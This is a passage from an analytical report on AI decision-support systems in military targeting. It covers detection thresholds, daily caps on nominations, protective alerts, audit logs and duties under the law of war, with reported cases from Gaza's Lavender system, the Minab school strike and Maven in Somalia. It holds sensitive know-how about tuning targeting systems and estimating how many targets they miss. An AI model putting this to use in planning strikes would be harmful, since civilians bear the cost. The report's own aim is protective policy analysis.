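| Just below the threshold | 471 | 26 | 100 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Lower | 9,415 | 10 | 200 | 0.2 | 47 |

This sample finds five times as many launchers as the simple one. The last column gives the weights, which correct for checking a larger share of one band than of the other:

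weight = objects in the band ÷ objects checked in the band

Suppose the checks find six launchers in the upper band and none in the lower. The estimate is 6 × 4.7, or about 28 hidden launchers. Ignoring the weights and applying the raw rate of 6 in 300 to all 9,886 would give 198, more than five times the true number.

The estimate is still rough, with a typical error (standard deviation) of about 23 launchers, compared with 34 for the simple random sample. Finding one launcher in the lower band would add 47 to the estimated total. Combining ten samples would reduce the error to about 7, but only if conditions stayed the same, and in war both sides may change tactics before the tenth sample is complete.

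From the upper band, a commander deciding whether to lower the threshold can estimate that the loose setting would show about 26 more launchers, and weigh that against roughly 445 more false alarms. The lower band needs checks too, because a model can fail badly on one kind of object. If the model gives very low scores to every launcher under snow, a sample taken only from near-misses won't reveal the problem.

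Neither band includes objects that the model failed to mark. To find those, analysts have to search random areas of the original images, as Lowrance and colleagues propose with their spot checks. Analysts can also use enemy fire to estimate coverage without relying on the team's checks. If radar traces rockets back to 50 launchers, and the system had shown operators 32 of them beforehand, this suggests coverage of about 64 per cent. The figure will be too high if launchers that fire are easier to see than those that don't.

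### Whether protective alerts should be exempt from caps

If protective alerts and nominations share a cap, an alert may never reach the operator, which is a strong reason to exempt alerts. The exemption need not overwhelm operators, because under a cap of 200 nominations a day, alerts attached to nominations can appear on at most 200 cases.

These alerts still take time. Suppose 20 of the 200 nominations would endanger civilians. A sensitive alert flags 19 of them, along with 54 of the other 180. If each of the 73 alerts adds five minutes to a check, the team can review only about 170 nominations a day. The cap on nominations should therefore fall, or operators will have to rush the checks that the alerts were meant to improve.

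Frequent alerts may also lose their effect. Only 19 of the sensitive version's 73 alerts are right, or 26 per cent, and people tend to act on alarms about as often as they expect them to be right. A stricter version might catch 14 of the 20 dangerous nominations and flag only 9 others, so 61 per cent of its alerts would be right. If operators did act this way, they would respond to about 5 of the sensitive version's 19 true alerts and 8 or 9 of the stricter version's 14. The sailor on the Stark who switched off his alarm is a real example of this problem, though he was listening for missiles and had other work to do.

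An exemption from the cap cannot solve this. The software could instead block approval until the operator answers the alert, and the sensitive version would then protect more people. But operators who must answer 73 alerts a day may learn to click through them. A safer design would block approval only for rare and serious alerts, such as one about a hospital on the No Strike List, and require a second officer to release the block. For other nominations, the screen could always show how many civilians are nearby and how far away they are.

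Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* goes further and proposes pass/fail tests to ensure that targeting algorithms do not recommend strikes where protected emblems are present. The Geneva Conventions and their protocols protect people and places that display the red cross, red crescent or red crystal. According to the article, the Pentagon does not specifically require its targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers. If the algorithms are tested before deployment, protection does not depend on a tired operator noticing an alert.

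Recognising emblems alone would leave many civilians unprotected. The article describes the Kabul strike and a 2023 Israeli strike near the Lebanese border that killed a grandmother and three girls. Before each attack, people had loaded water jugs into a car. The article does not mention an emblem on either car, and nobody outside the militaries knows whether software nominated either one as a target. Many aid groups also use their own logos, so a test limited to the three emblems could miss their vehicles.

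An enemy could paint a red cross on a lorry carrying rockets. *Just Security* acknowledges this risk, but argues that such a crime does not remove the duty to protect civilians. If the software silently dropped every nomination with an emblem, operators would never see the lorry, which would also be a missed detection. If the software instead showed the nomination but blocked approval, a senior officer could investigate it. Random checks should cover any nominations that the software drops.

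Some protective alerts can't be attached to a nomination in the queue. For example, if an ambulance arrives after an officer has approved a strike, the case is already closed on the reviewer's screen. The alert has to go straight to someone who can still stop the attack, and no daily cap should delay it.

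## Whether limits hold when a campaign demands targets

A threshold or a cap protects people only while commanders keep to it. An officer who chose a strict setting in peacetime may loosen it in the first week of a war, when superiors want more targets than the system shows. There is some evidence from Gaza, Iran and Somalia on whether limits hold, much of it from people who spoke anonymously. It covers thresholds, rules on checking and limits on civilian deaths, but not caps, because there is no known cap to study.

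### Gaza

Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings for attack, and its Lavender system marks people. Israeli officials have described a large rise in target production. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who said that a new AI-based targeting unit generated 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, whereas the military had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza. He was comparing a war with quiet years, and the unit had hundreds of staff, so software can't account for the whole increase. An official statement in November 2023 said that Gospel produced targets "at a fast pace" while keeping harm to non-combatants to a minimum.

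The number of targets struck also rose. The daily rates below are calculated from totals that the magazine collected:

| Israeli campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Intelligence officers who served in 2014 and 2021 told the magazine that at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force ran out of targets with military value. This shortage limited those campaigns, although nobody had designed it as a limit. Gospel probably helped to remove it, but so did a wider choice of what to attack. In the first five days of the 2023 war, about half of the targets were what the military called "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. One member of the targeting unit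 said, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate."

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that the AI system Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system learned from data on known members. People with a high enough rating became potential targets.

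According to these officers, the demand for targets grew before the checks weakened. In earlier wars, the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after a long process of gathering evidence on each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred Lavender selections and found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the reasons for the selections or the raw intelligence. At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people.

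One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. This check could not catch most of the mistakes the officers described, which included selecting as targets police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name.

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said superiors kept shouting at his team to bring more targets. He added that the definition of a Hamas operative was sometimes broader, and when it was, the system marked police and civil defence staff. A broader definition can lengthen a list as much as a lower threshold does, but a record of the threshold alone would not show that the definition had changed.

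If the threshold fell, the error rate probably rose above 10 per cent, because people with lower ratings are less likely to be militants. Suppose the original threshold marked 20,000 people with 90 per cent accuracy, and a lower one added 17,000 with 60 per cent accuracy. The full list would then be 76 per cent accurate and include 8,800 people marked by mistake, compared with 3,700 if accuracy had stayed at 90 per cent. The 20,000 and the 60 per cent are invented for this example.

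Some of the officers defended the method. B. put more trust in statistics than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said that in war there was no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army accepted the errors.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. The IDF calls Lavender "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to give current information about members of armed groups, not a list of people confirmed as eligible for attack. It says its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the extra restrictions in IDF directives. The IDF also says its legal policy on who is a lawful target did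 not change during the war.

The IDF also says that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. Commanders base that judgement on what they know before the strike. Staff choose munitions to suit the target's surroundings and the likely effect on civilians. Most munitions are precision-guided, and aircraft systems calculate where to release the others. The IDF accuses Hamas of using civilians as human shields and of placing fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities. It says that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives, tries to reduce civilian harm where feasible, and investigates exceptional incidents. It "outright rejects" the claim that it has any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

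Both accounts of checking could be accurate, because the reply describes what the directives require and the officers describe what people did. The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an Israeli colonel who led an AI centre in military intelligence. He described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions.

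The evidence for a scoring system with a threshold is therefore fairly good, but the claim that the army lowered the threshold is less well supported, because Abraham attributes it to B. alone. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully test them without access to the systems, though the evidence suggests more concern with speed than with accuracy.

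Two of Abraham's officers also said that the army loosened a numerical limit in the first weeks of the war. It had previously accepted no civilian deaths when it attacked a low-ranking militant. They said it then allowed up to 15 or 20 for each one that Lavender marked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The IDF denies that it decides by category how many civilian deaths to accept. If the officers are right, this is the closest known test of whether a numerical limit holds during a campaign.

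### Iran

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, including more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. That averages about 340 a day, fewer than Israel reported in Gaza. These totals don't show how much AI contributed, because a force with enough aircraft and missiles could strike 1,000 targets in a day from a list that people had compiled over years.

*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, cites a *Washington Post* report that the Maven Smart System generated and prioritised targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI helped staff process large amounts of data and people made the final decisions on what to attack and when. *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, in Zee News, cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with an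 internal Pentagon investigation said Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

The investigation concerned a strike on 28 February in which two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the details come from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

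The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Planners in 2026 therefore still had the school listed as a military site.

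Officials said the order for an overwhelming air assault had left less time to finalise targets. They also blamed cuts to the teams that assess civilian harm. No one on those teams reviewed the school. Some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect old or conflicting intelligence. Zee News found no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The company has since added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the tool had already found some anomalies.

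Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in the Iranian city of Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

A stricter threshold would probably not have saved the school, because the database would have supported a military label at any threshold. A longer check might have, because a reviewer with ten minutes could have looked at a recent image and seen the playground. But a reviewer who only compared the nomination with the database would have found that they matched, however long the check took. The case therefore supports a limit that protects both the time for a check and the evidence it must include. It also shows that an order to strike more targets sooner can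 weaken checks even if nobody changes a setting.

### Somalia

Maven reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017. In November 2026 Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, published an analysis of civilian harm with The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. It compares alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, the comparison covers all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike are calculated:

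| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

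The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The White House would neither confirm nor deny the change. According to Shabibi's analysis, the administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

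The looser rules applied for about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes two policies. Comparing only those nine months with the later period would be a fairer test of Maven, but it would leave few strikes to count. Katrina Manson reports that analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first algorithms, so Maven may have contributed little to the early strikes. She also reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, but Shabibi does not apply that figure to Somalia.

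Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but acknowledges that AI's role is almost impossible to establish without knowing which strikes used it. According to Bot Mutiny, the article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians in them.

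Shabibi can connect Maven to one particular attack, which took place in Syria during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but this did not establish who was in it. A more sensitive setting would produce more detections of this kind, and someone would need time to find out who was in each vehicle.

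Manson also quotes Colin Carroll, who oversaw Maven's integration, describing Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. That suggests settings may be loosest where few outsiders are watching.

### How a demand for targets loosens a setting

If superiors want the same number of targets every day, the quality of the list falls as the best ones run out. In the earlier illustration, an area holds 100 launchers among 10,000 objects, and the strict setting shows 114 outputs. Suppose a commander demands 114 new outputs every day, operators deal with each day's list, and no new objects appear. The team can meet the demand only by lowering the threshold:

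| Day | New outputs | Launchers | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 64 | 50 | 56% |
| 2 | 114 | 14 | 100 | 12% |
| 3 | 114 | 6 | 108 | 5% |

A superior who looks only at the number of outputs would see three equally productive days. In a real war, new launchers would appear and the decline would be slower, but the incentive would be the same. B.'s account of Lavender fits this pattern, because he said his team finished its targets quickly and then lowered its standard for choosing them. The Pentagon's AI strategy creates a milder form of this incentive by measuring speed and usage.

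Even with a fixed threshold, staff would still be under pressure to produce targets. They could broaden the definition of a target, accept more civilian deaths or shorten the checks, and any of these would raise the number of strikes. The public cannot trace such changes. No published record shows who lowered Lavender's threshold, when, or by how much, and the Minab findings have not been published.

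### Who may change a setting

One safeguard is to take the decision to loosen limits away from the unit that needs targets. The unit could tighten its own settings at any time, but only an officer outside it, whose superiors don't judge performance by target numbers, could loosen them. Such an officer would need to be on duty day and night, because an hour's wait for permission could give a launcher time to fire. The unit might be allowed to loosen a setting immediately in an emergency, but the old value would return after 24 hours unless the outside officer renewed the change.

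This would protect a targeting team from a local commander who demands more targets, but it would do little against pressure from senior leaders. The reported change to the rules in Somalia came from the president, and the Israeli army reportedly decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. When a government wants looser limits, an officer one level above the targeting team is unlikely to stop it.

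### What a log should record

A log makes such changes visible but doesn't prevent them. Each entry should give the old and new values, the person who made the change, the reason, and the expected number of extra outputs and false alarms. The log should also cover changes to target definitions, limits on civilian deaths, required checking times and model versions. Otherwise, staff could loosen the system by changing whichever of these the log left out.

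The software should automatically send a copy of the log outside the unit, to someone who has to read it. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab recorded them in a system that target planners didn't use. A log that nobody reads until after an inquiry would have the same weakness.

If Israeli systems logged when analysts opened each file and what evidence they consulted, an independent auditor could also use those logs to check the officer's account of 20-second reviews and the IDF's claim of independent verification.

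### Automatic reviews

The same records can trigger a review when operators check cases too quickly or approve too many. Suppose the team of six normally approves 80 per cent of its 200 daily cases and spends ten minutes on each. The software could trigger a review if the typical check took less than five minutes, or if the team approved more than 90 per cent of cases in a day. Random variation would almost never push the whole team above 90 per cent, but a single operator with 33 cases a day would exceed it by chance about one day in twelve, so individual rates need to be measured over a longer period, such as a week.

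A high approval rate can also have a good cause, such as an improved model, and an operator can leave a file open without reading it, so the reviewers would have to look at the cases themselves. If 10 per cent of recent approvals were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain about five mistakes, with about a one in 200 chance of containing none.

Checks should continue after a good result. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army measured Lavender's accuracy at 90 per cent, then used that figure to justify dropping independent checks. A sample describes the system only at the settings in use when staff took it, so any looser threshold or broader definition should require a new sample.

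The review also needs an immediate effect, or a busy commander will postpone it. The software could return to the last approved settings and release new nominations only as fast as the team can check them at ten minutes each. Warnings of incoming attack would continue as normal. A commander who wanted the faster flow back would then have a reason to supply the reviewers quickly. But a commander under pressure could raise the levels that trigger a review, so changing them should need the same outside permission as lowering a threshold.

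## What the law of war and military policy require

A government can drop a limit it set for itself, but it cannot lawfully ignore the law of war. No treaty limits how many AI outputs an operator may receive, or how quickly, so any legal limit would have to follow from duties that apply to every attack, whether or not software proposed the target.

### The duties to verify and to take constant care

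The main text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. It requires *constant care* to spare civilians in all military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must also "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule called *proportionality*. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

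The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol. However, in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) says the duty to verify is likely part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the protocol.

The duty to verify applies to attacks, not to AI outputs. Operators who receive 1,000 nominations, check 50 properly and leave the rest unopened have not broken it. The duty of constant care gives supporters of caps a better argument, because it covers how a headquarters organises its work. A commander who sends operators far more nominations than they can check, then demands that they clear the list, is arguably failing in that duty before anyone approves a strike.

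Wolf divides targeting with AI into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies to all of them. Someone decides which groups or objects are lawful targets, chooses a method for recognising them and selects the features to look for. Software and operators then sort people or objects into targets and non-targets, and someone finds the target's location. A mistake at any stage can lead to an attack on civilians. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building. Checking the legal status of the intended building more carefully could not have prevented the bombing.

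On this reading, the duty applies when a commander sets a threshold or picks a fast method over a slower one, so a ten-minute check at the end would not excuse making that choice carelessly.

### What "feasible" means

Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf treats a precaution as feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, which include delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops and missed targets. He also counts slower processing as a drawback, because the same number of operators can process fewer targets if they take longer over each one.

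The same precaution can be required with one system and optional with another. Suppose an extra check halves the number of false target nominations. If 200 of every 1,000 nominations are false, the check removes 100. If only 10 are false, it removes 5, and a commander has a better case for skipping it when time is short.

Setting a threshold involves the same weighing. Wolf imagines a system that selects people by a set of features. Of those who show every feature, 99 per cent are real targets, but only half of all real targets show every feature. If there are 1,000 real targets, this strict setting selects 500 of them and about 5 civilians. Suppose a looser setting selects 800 real targets with 90 per cent accuracy. It would also select about 89 civilians. More than one in five of the people added by the looser setting would be civilians, which a commander who considers only overall accuracy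 could miss.

### When the attacker creates the time pressure

Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a fast AI-enabled method cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for inadequate checks. Article 57 does not mention time pressure that a force creates for itself, so this is an advocacy group's interpretation of "feasible". Wolf's analysis partly supports it, because he expects commanders to take precautions at several stages, including the choice of method. But he also counts slower operations as a military disadvantage, so a commander could defend some haste, for example to preserve surprise.

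The argument is strongest for fixed sites. The attacker has usually chosen when to strike a depot on a list for the first day of a war, whereas the enemy sets the deadline for stopping a launcher that is about to fire. Twenty people who each spend 5.6 hours a day on cases could check 1,000 fixed sites, at ten minutes each, in a day and a half. They would need to recheck any site that might have changed, but a force planning an assault for weeks could hardly claim it had no time. The school at Minab was a fixed site, and satellite images had shown its playground for years.

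The distinction is less clear once fighting starts. Troops within range of an enemy launcher cannot wait for a long check, even if their own side chose to begin the attack that the launcher crew is responding to.

### Whether the law implies a number

If a proper check takes ten minutes, six operators can complete about 200 a day. Supporters of a legal limit could argue that approving more than 200 targets a day would break the duty to verify. To test this argument, suppose that 5 per cent of nominations are false, and that operators catch 40 per cent of the false ones with a two-minute check and 80 per cent with a ten-minute check. Suppose also that they never reject a valid nomination.

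| Arrangement | Nominations checked | False ones approved | Valid ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 operators, two minutes each | 1,000 | 30 | 950 |
| 6 operators, ten minutes each | 200 | 2 | 190 |
| 30 operators, ten minutes each | 1,000 | 10 | 950 |

The cap prevents 28 false approvals, mostly by reducing the number of targets attacked. Even with two-minute checks, 200 nominations would lead to only 6 false approvals. The longer check prevents 4 of those 6, and the duty to verify most clearly covers this part of the gain.

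The duty also leaves the commander a choice of methods. If 24 more trained reviewers are available, adding them would protect civilians without giving up any valid targets, and the commander would find it hard to call that infeasible. If they are not, the commander must weigh 28 false approvals against 760 valid targets that nobody would examine. Wolf offers no common unit for weighing civilian lives against military gains, and two reasonable officers could disagree.

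The law therefore implies a numerical limit only after someone has decided how long a proper check takes with the staff available. That time will differ between a launcher firing at troops and a depot in a town. That limit would also apply to the number of attacks approved, not the number of outputs shown on a screen.

A very short check is easier to challenge. A check that only confirms the person is a man, much like the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's selections, catches a mistaken selection only if the person is a woman. If 100 people were listed by mistake and 5 of them were women, 95 would stay on the list. Where a fuller check was feasible, such a brief one would be hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, and a court could reach that conclusion even if no rule set a daily limit.

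### Proportionality at speed

A commander has to judge for each attack how many civilian deaths would be "excessive", because no measurement can show this in the way that a recent photograph can show that a building is a school. Critics of fast AI-assisted targeting fear that the software's estimates will replace this judgement. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), from an expert commission that the Dutch government launched in 2023, warns of *anchoring*, in which an early AI estimate of casualties can influence a commander's judgement even after new data contradict it.

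American forces have used a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed a more senior officer's approval. The cut-off did not make any strike lawful, but an officer with a cut-off of ten could easily come to see nine deaths as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped the measure from its doctrine by 2018.

Proportionality also does little to restrain the number of attacks, because commanders apply it to each one separately. Suppose they expect 400 attacks to kill one civilian each and reasonably judge every attack proportionate. Nobody has had to decide whether the expected total of 400 deaths is excessive. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, add that attacks in quick succession can expose civilians to harm before anyone discovers them. Slowing the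 pace would reduce that danger, though the proportionality rule does not clearly require it.

Supporters of faster analysis reply that commanders need good information to obey the law and that software can supply it sooner. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report suggestions that AI could improve estimates of civilian harm, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure. AI can also save people from reading intelligence manually, which leaves them more time to think. Wolf sees no inherent reason for AI methods to produce more false identifications than traditional ones.

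Whether civilians benefit depends on how commanders use the time that software saves. Suppose an operator spends ten minutes on each case, six collecting evidence and four judging it, and software cuts the collecting to one minute. The operator could then spend nine minutes judging each case, or still spend four and handle twice as many cases.

Under Wolf's test, faster tools should also raise the legal standard, because a precaution becomes more feasible as its military disadvantages shrink. If software can find yesterday's satellite image in seconds, a commander can no longer justify skipping it by saying that it takes an hour to find. Forces with good decision support would then have to make more checks to protect civilians than forces without it.

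### Why autonomous weapons face limits that decision support does not

The ICRC wants to limit how many engagements an autonomous weapon may carry out, but it has not proposed an equivalent limit on how many outputs a decision support system may produce. A comparison by Blanchard and Bruun helps explain the difference.

The user of an autonomous weapon judges whether an attack is lawful before switching the weapon on. That judgement has to remain valid while the weapon selects and strikes targets, and it may become outdated if the weapon runs for a long time or the surroundings change. Designers can keep the weapon's behaviour within what the user could foresee by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. For example, a weapon limited to three attacks can make at most three wrong ones before a person has to reassess.

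When AI is used for decision support, a person decides before every attack. A false output causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, so Blanchard and Bruun would focus safeguards on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard outputs. If they can, a numerical limit on outputs seems less necessary.

This reasoning fails when operators approve nearly everything. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can lead an operator to passively approve a decision support system's recommendations, which turns the system into an autonomous weapon in practice. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each nomination and accepts them all would approve 180 in an hour, while the autonomous weapon in the example would have to stop after three. The same equipment can fall into either category, as a Patriot battery does when its crew switches between manual and automatic mode.

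An armed force could therefore base a limit on how operators behave, whatever the system is called. If planted false cases showed that operators approve most mistakes, the reason for treating decision-support systems more leniently would no longer hold.

### What current policies cover

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including semi-autonomous ones that cue or prioritise targets for an operator. It appears not to cover decision support software that is separate from any weapon. The directive requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or seek further instructions.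 It does not limit the number or pace of outputs that people review.

The House proposal of June 2026, part of work on the 2027 defence bill, would address the gap in coverage by bringing AI systems that support strike planning under governance rules. It could lead to more testing and clearer responsibility for these systems, but the proposal as reported includes no numerical limit. It would need the Senate's agreement and the president's signature to become law.

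None of GC REAIM's five core recommendations limits the volume or pace of alerts or targets. The commission wants states to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life, backed by training and rigorous testing. It also recommends a binding agreement that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It recognises that the speed and complexity of AI could turn people into "rubber stampers". It suggests standards for judging whether a system is ready for people to use, in addition to the usual technical ones. Testing against such standards could measure how many cases an operator can handle with the system, although the commission does not propose a maximum.

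An expert group at the United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons since 2016, but its mandate centres on weapons that act without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun found in June 2025 that no international forum was dedicated to discussing how to regulate decision support. States could add it to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or deal with it only as part of military AI in general. Adding it to the existing talks would use the expertise already there but might cover only the systems most like weapons. A separate process could cover more but would need new staff and might produce conflicting rules.

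UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, where Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the speed and scale of these systems "within the cognitive capacities of users". Of these proposals, this is the closest to a limit based on review capacity, but it gives no number. Human Rights Watch presents it as a condition for ending a moratorium on AI-based targeting decisions, not as a way to continue such targeting now.

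### How a limit could enter practice

An armed force could use any of four existing procedures to limit how many AI alerts and targets reach its operators, and none requires a new treaty. The procedures are shown here with illustrative rules.

| Procedure | Who decides | Possible rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Government lawyers, before first use | Use the system only at rates tested with real operators | States may not accept that the software needs a review |
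| Procurement contract | Defence ministry and supplier | Software must be able to hold outputs above a set rate and log any change | Commanders may leave the function switched off |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and senior commanders | Above 200 approvals a day, a more senior officer must approve each further target | Leaders can relax the rule in secret |
| Commander's order | Operational commander | Allow at least ten minutes for each fixed target | The same commander can cancel it |

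Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means or methods of warfare. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it is unclear how far this requirement covers decision support. The ICRC argues that it covers systems built into weapon platforms and those that influence how forces use weapons. If a state agrees, its lawyers could treat the rate of outputs as part of the method under review. For example, they could approve a system for 6 cases an hour if testers found that operators caught most false nominations at that rate, and require another test before anyone used it at an untested rate of 50.

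GC REAIM says legal weapons reviews may not be enough on their own, because private companies now develop so much military technology. It wants states to use procurement and contracts to make suppliers show early how they will reduce risks. It also recommends keeping records of where humans intervened and how the model was configured. A contract could require the software to log how many outputs each operator received and how long they spent on each. Auditors would need this information to enforce any limit. Building in these logging functions before delivery would probably be easier than requesting them during a war.

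Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law and can differ between operations. A limit on pace could work like the old casualty cut-off, by sending decisions beyond the limit to a more senior officer instead of stopping them. In a major offensive, a team could then exceed 200 approvals a day if senior officers had time to examine the extra cases. But officers might start to treat the first 200 as safe, just as they could treat nine expected deaths as acceptable under a cut-off of ten, so the rule would also need to state a checking time for the first 200.

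A commander's order is the quickest of the four and can reflect local conditions, such as a move from open country into a city. It could set a longer checking time for targets in towns and a shorter one for launchers that are firing. It is also the easiest to cancel, so it works better for tightening an existing limit than as the only source of one. If the rules of engagement set a minimum checking time, a local commander could lengthen it immediately but would need higher approval to shorten it.
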